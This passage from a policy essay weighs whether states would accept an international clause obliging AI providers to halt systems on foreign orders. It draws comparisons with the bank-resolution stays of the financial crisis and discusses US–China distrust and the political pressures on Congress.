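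A defender of the clause could answer that the United States can already cut allies off, as it did in June, and that it would at least have to give reasons, set a time limit and pay compensation under the clause. That argument is persuasive only if Washington agrees to use the clause instead of its other powers. Otherwise it would gain a new way to stop systems abroad and keep the old ones. The bank regulators avoided some of this suspicion because several countries acted together.

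Rivals outside the arrangement are harder to deal with than outsiders were in banking. A fund that refused the stays lost access to the largest dealers and probably got worse prices elsewhere. A developer that refused a halt-recognition clause might find a Chinese provider or buy its own machines. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections of confidential model weights and training. The clause would not require such inspections, but the two countries would still have to trust that the provider had really stopped the system, and they lack that trust.

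The bank standard also followed a shared disaster, since taxpayers in many countries had just paid for rescues. Wilkinson and colleagues find that lasting international rules usually follow such a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed officials, but it did not impose losses on many countries at once. American voters' concern about AI does create pressure for legislation, but mainly for controls on American companies and data centres. It gives members of Congress little reason to make those companies obey an order from Seoul or Brussels.
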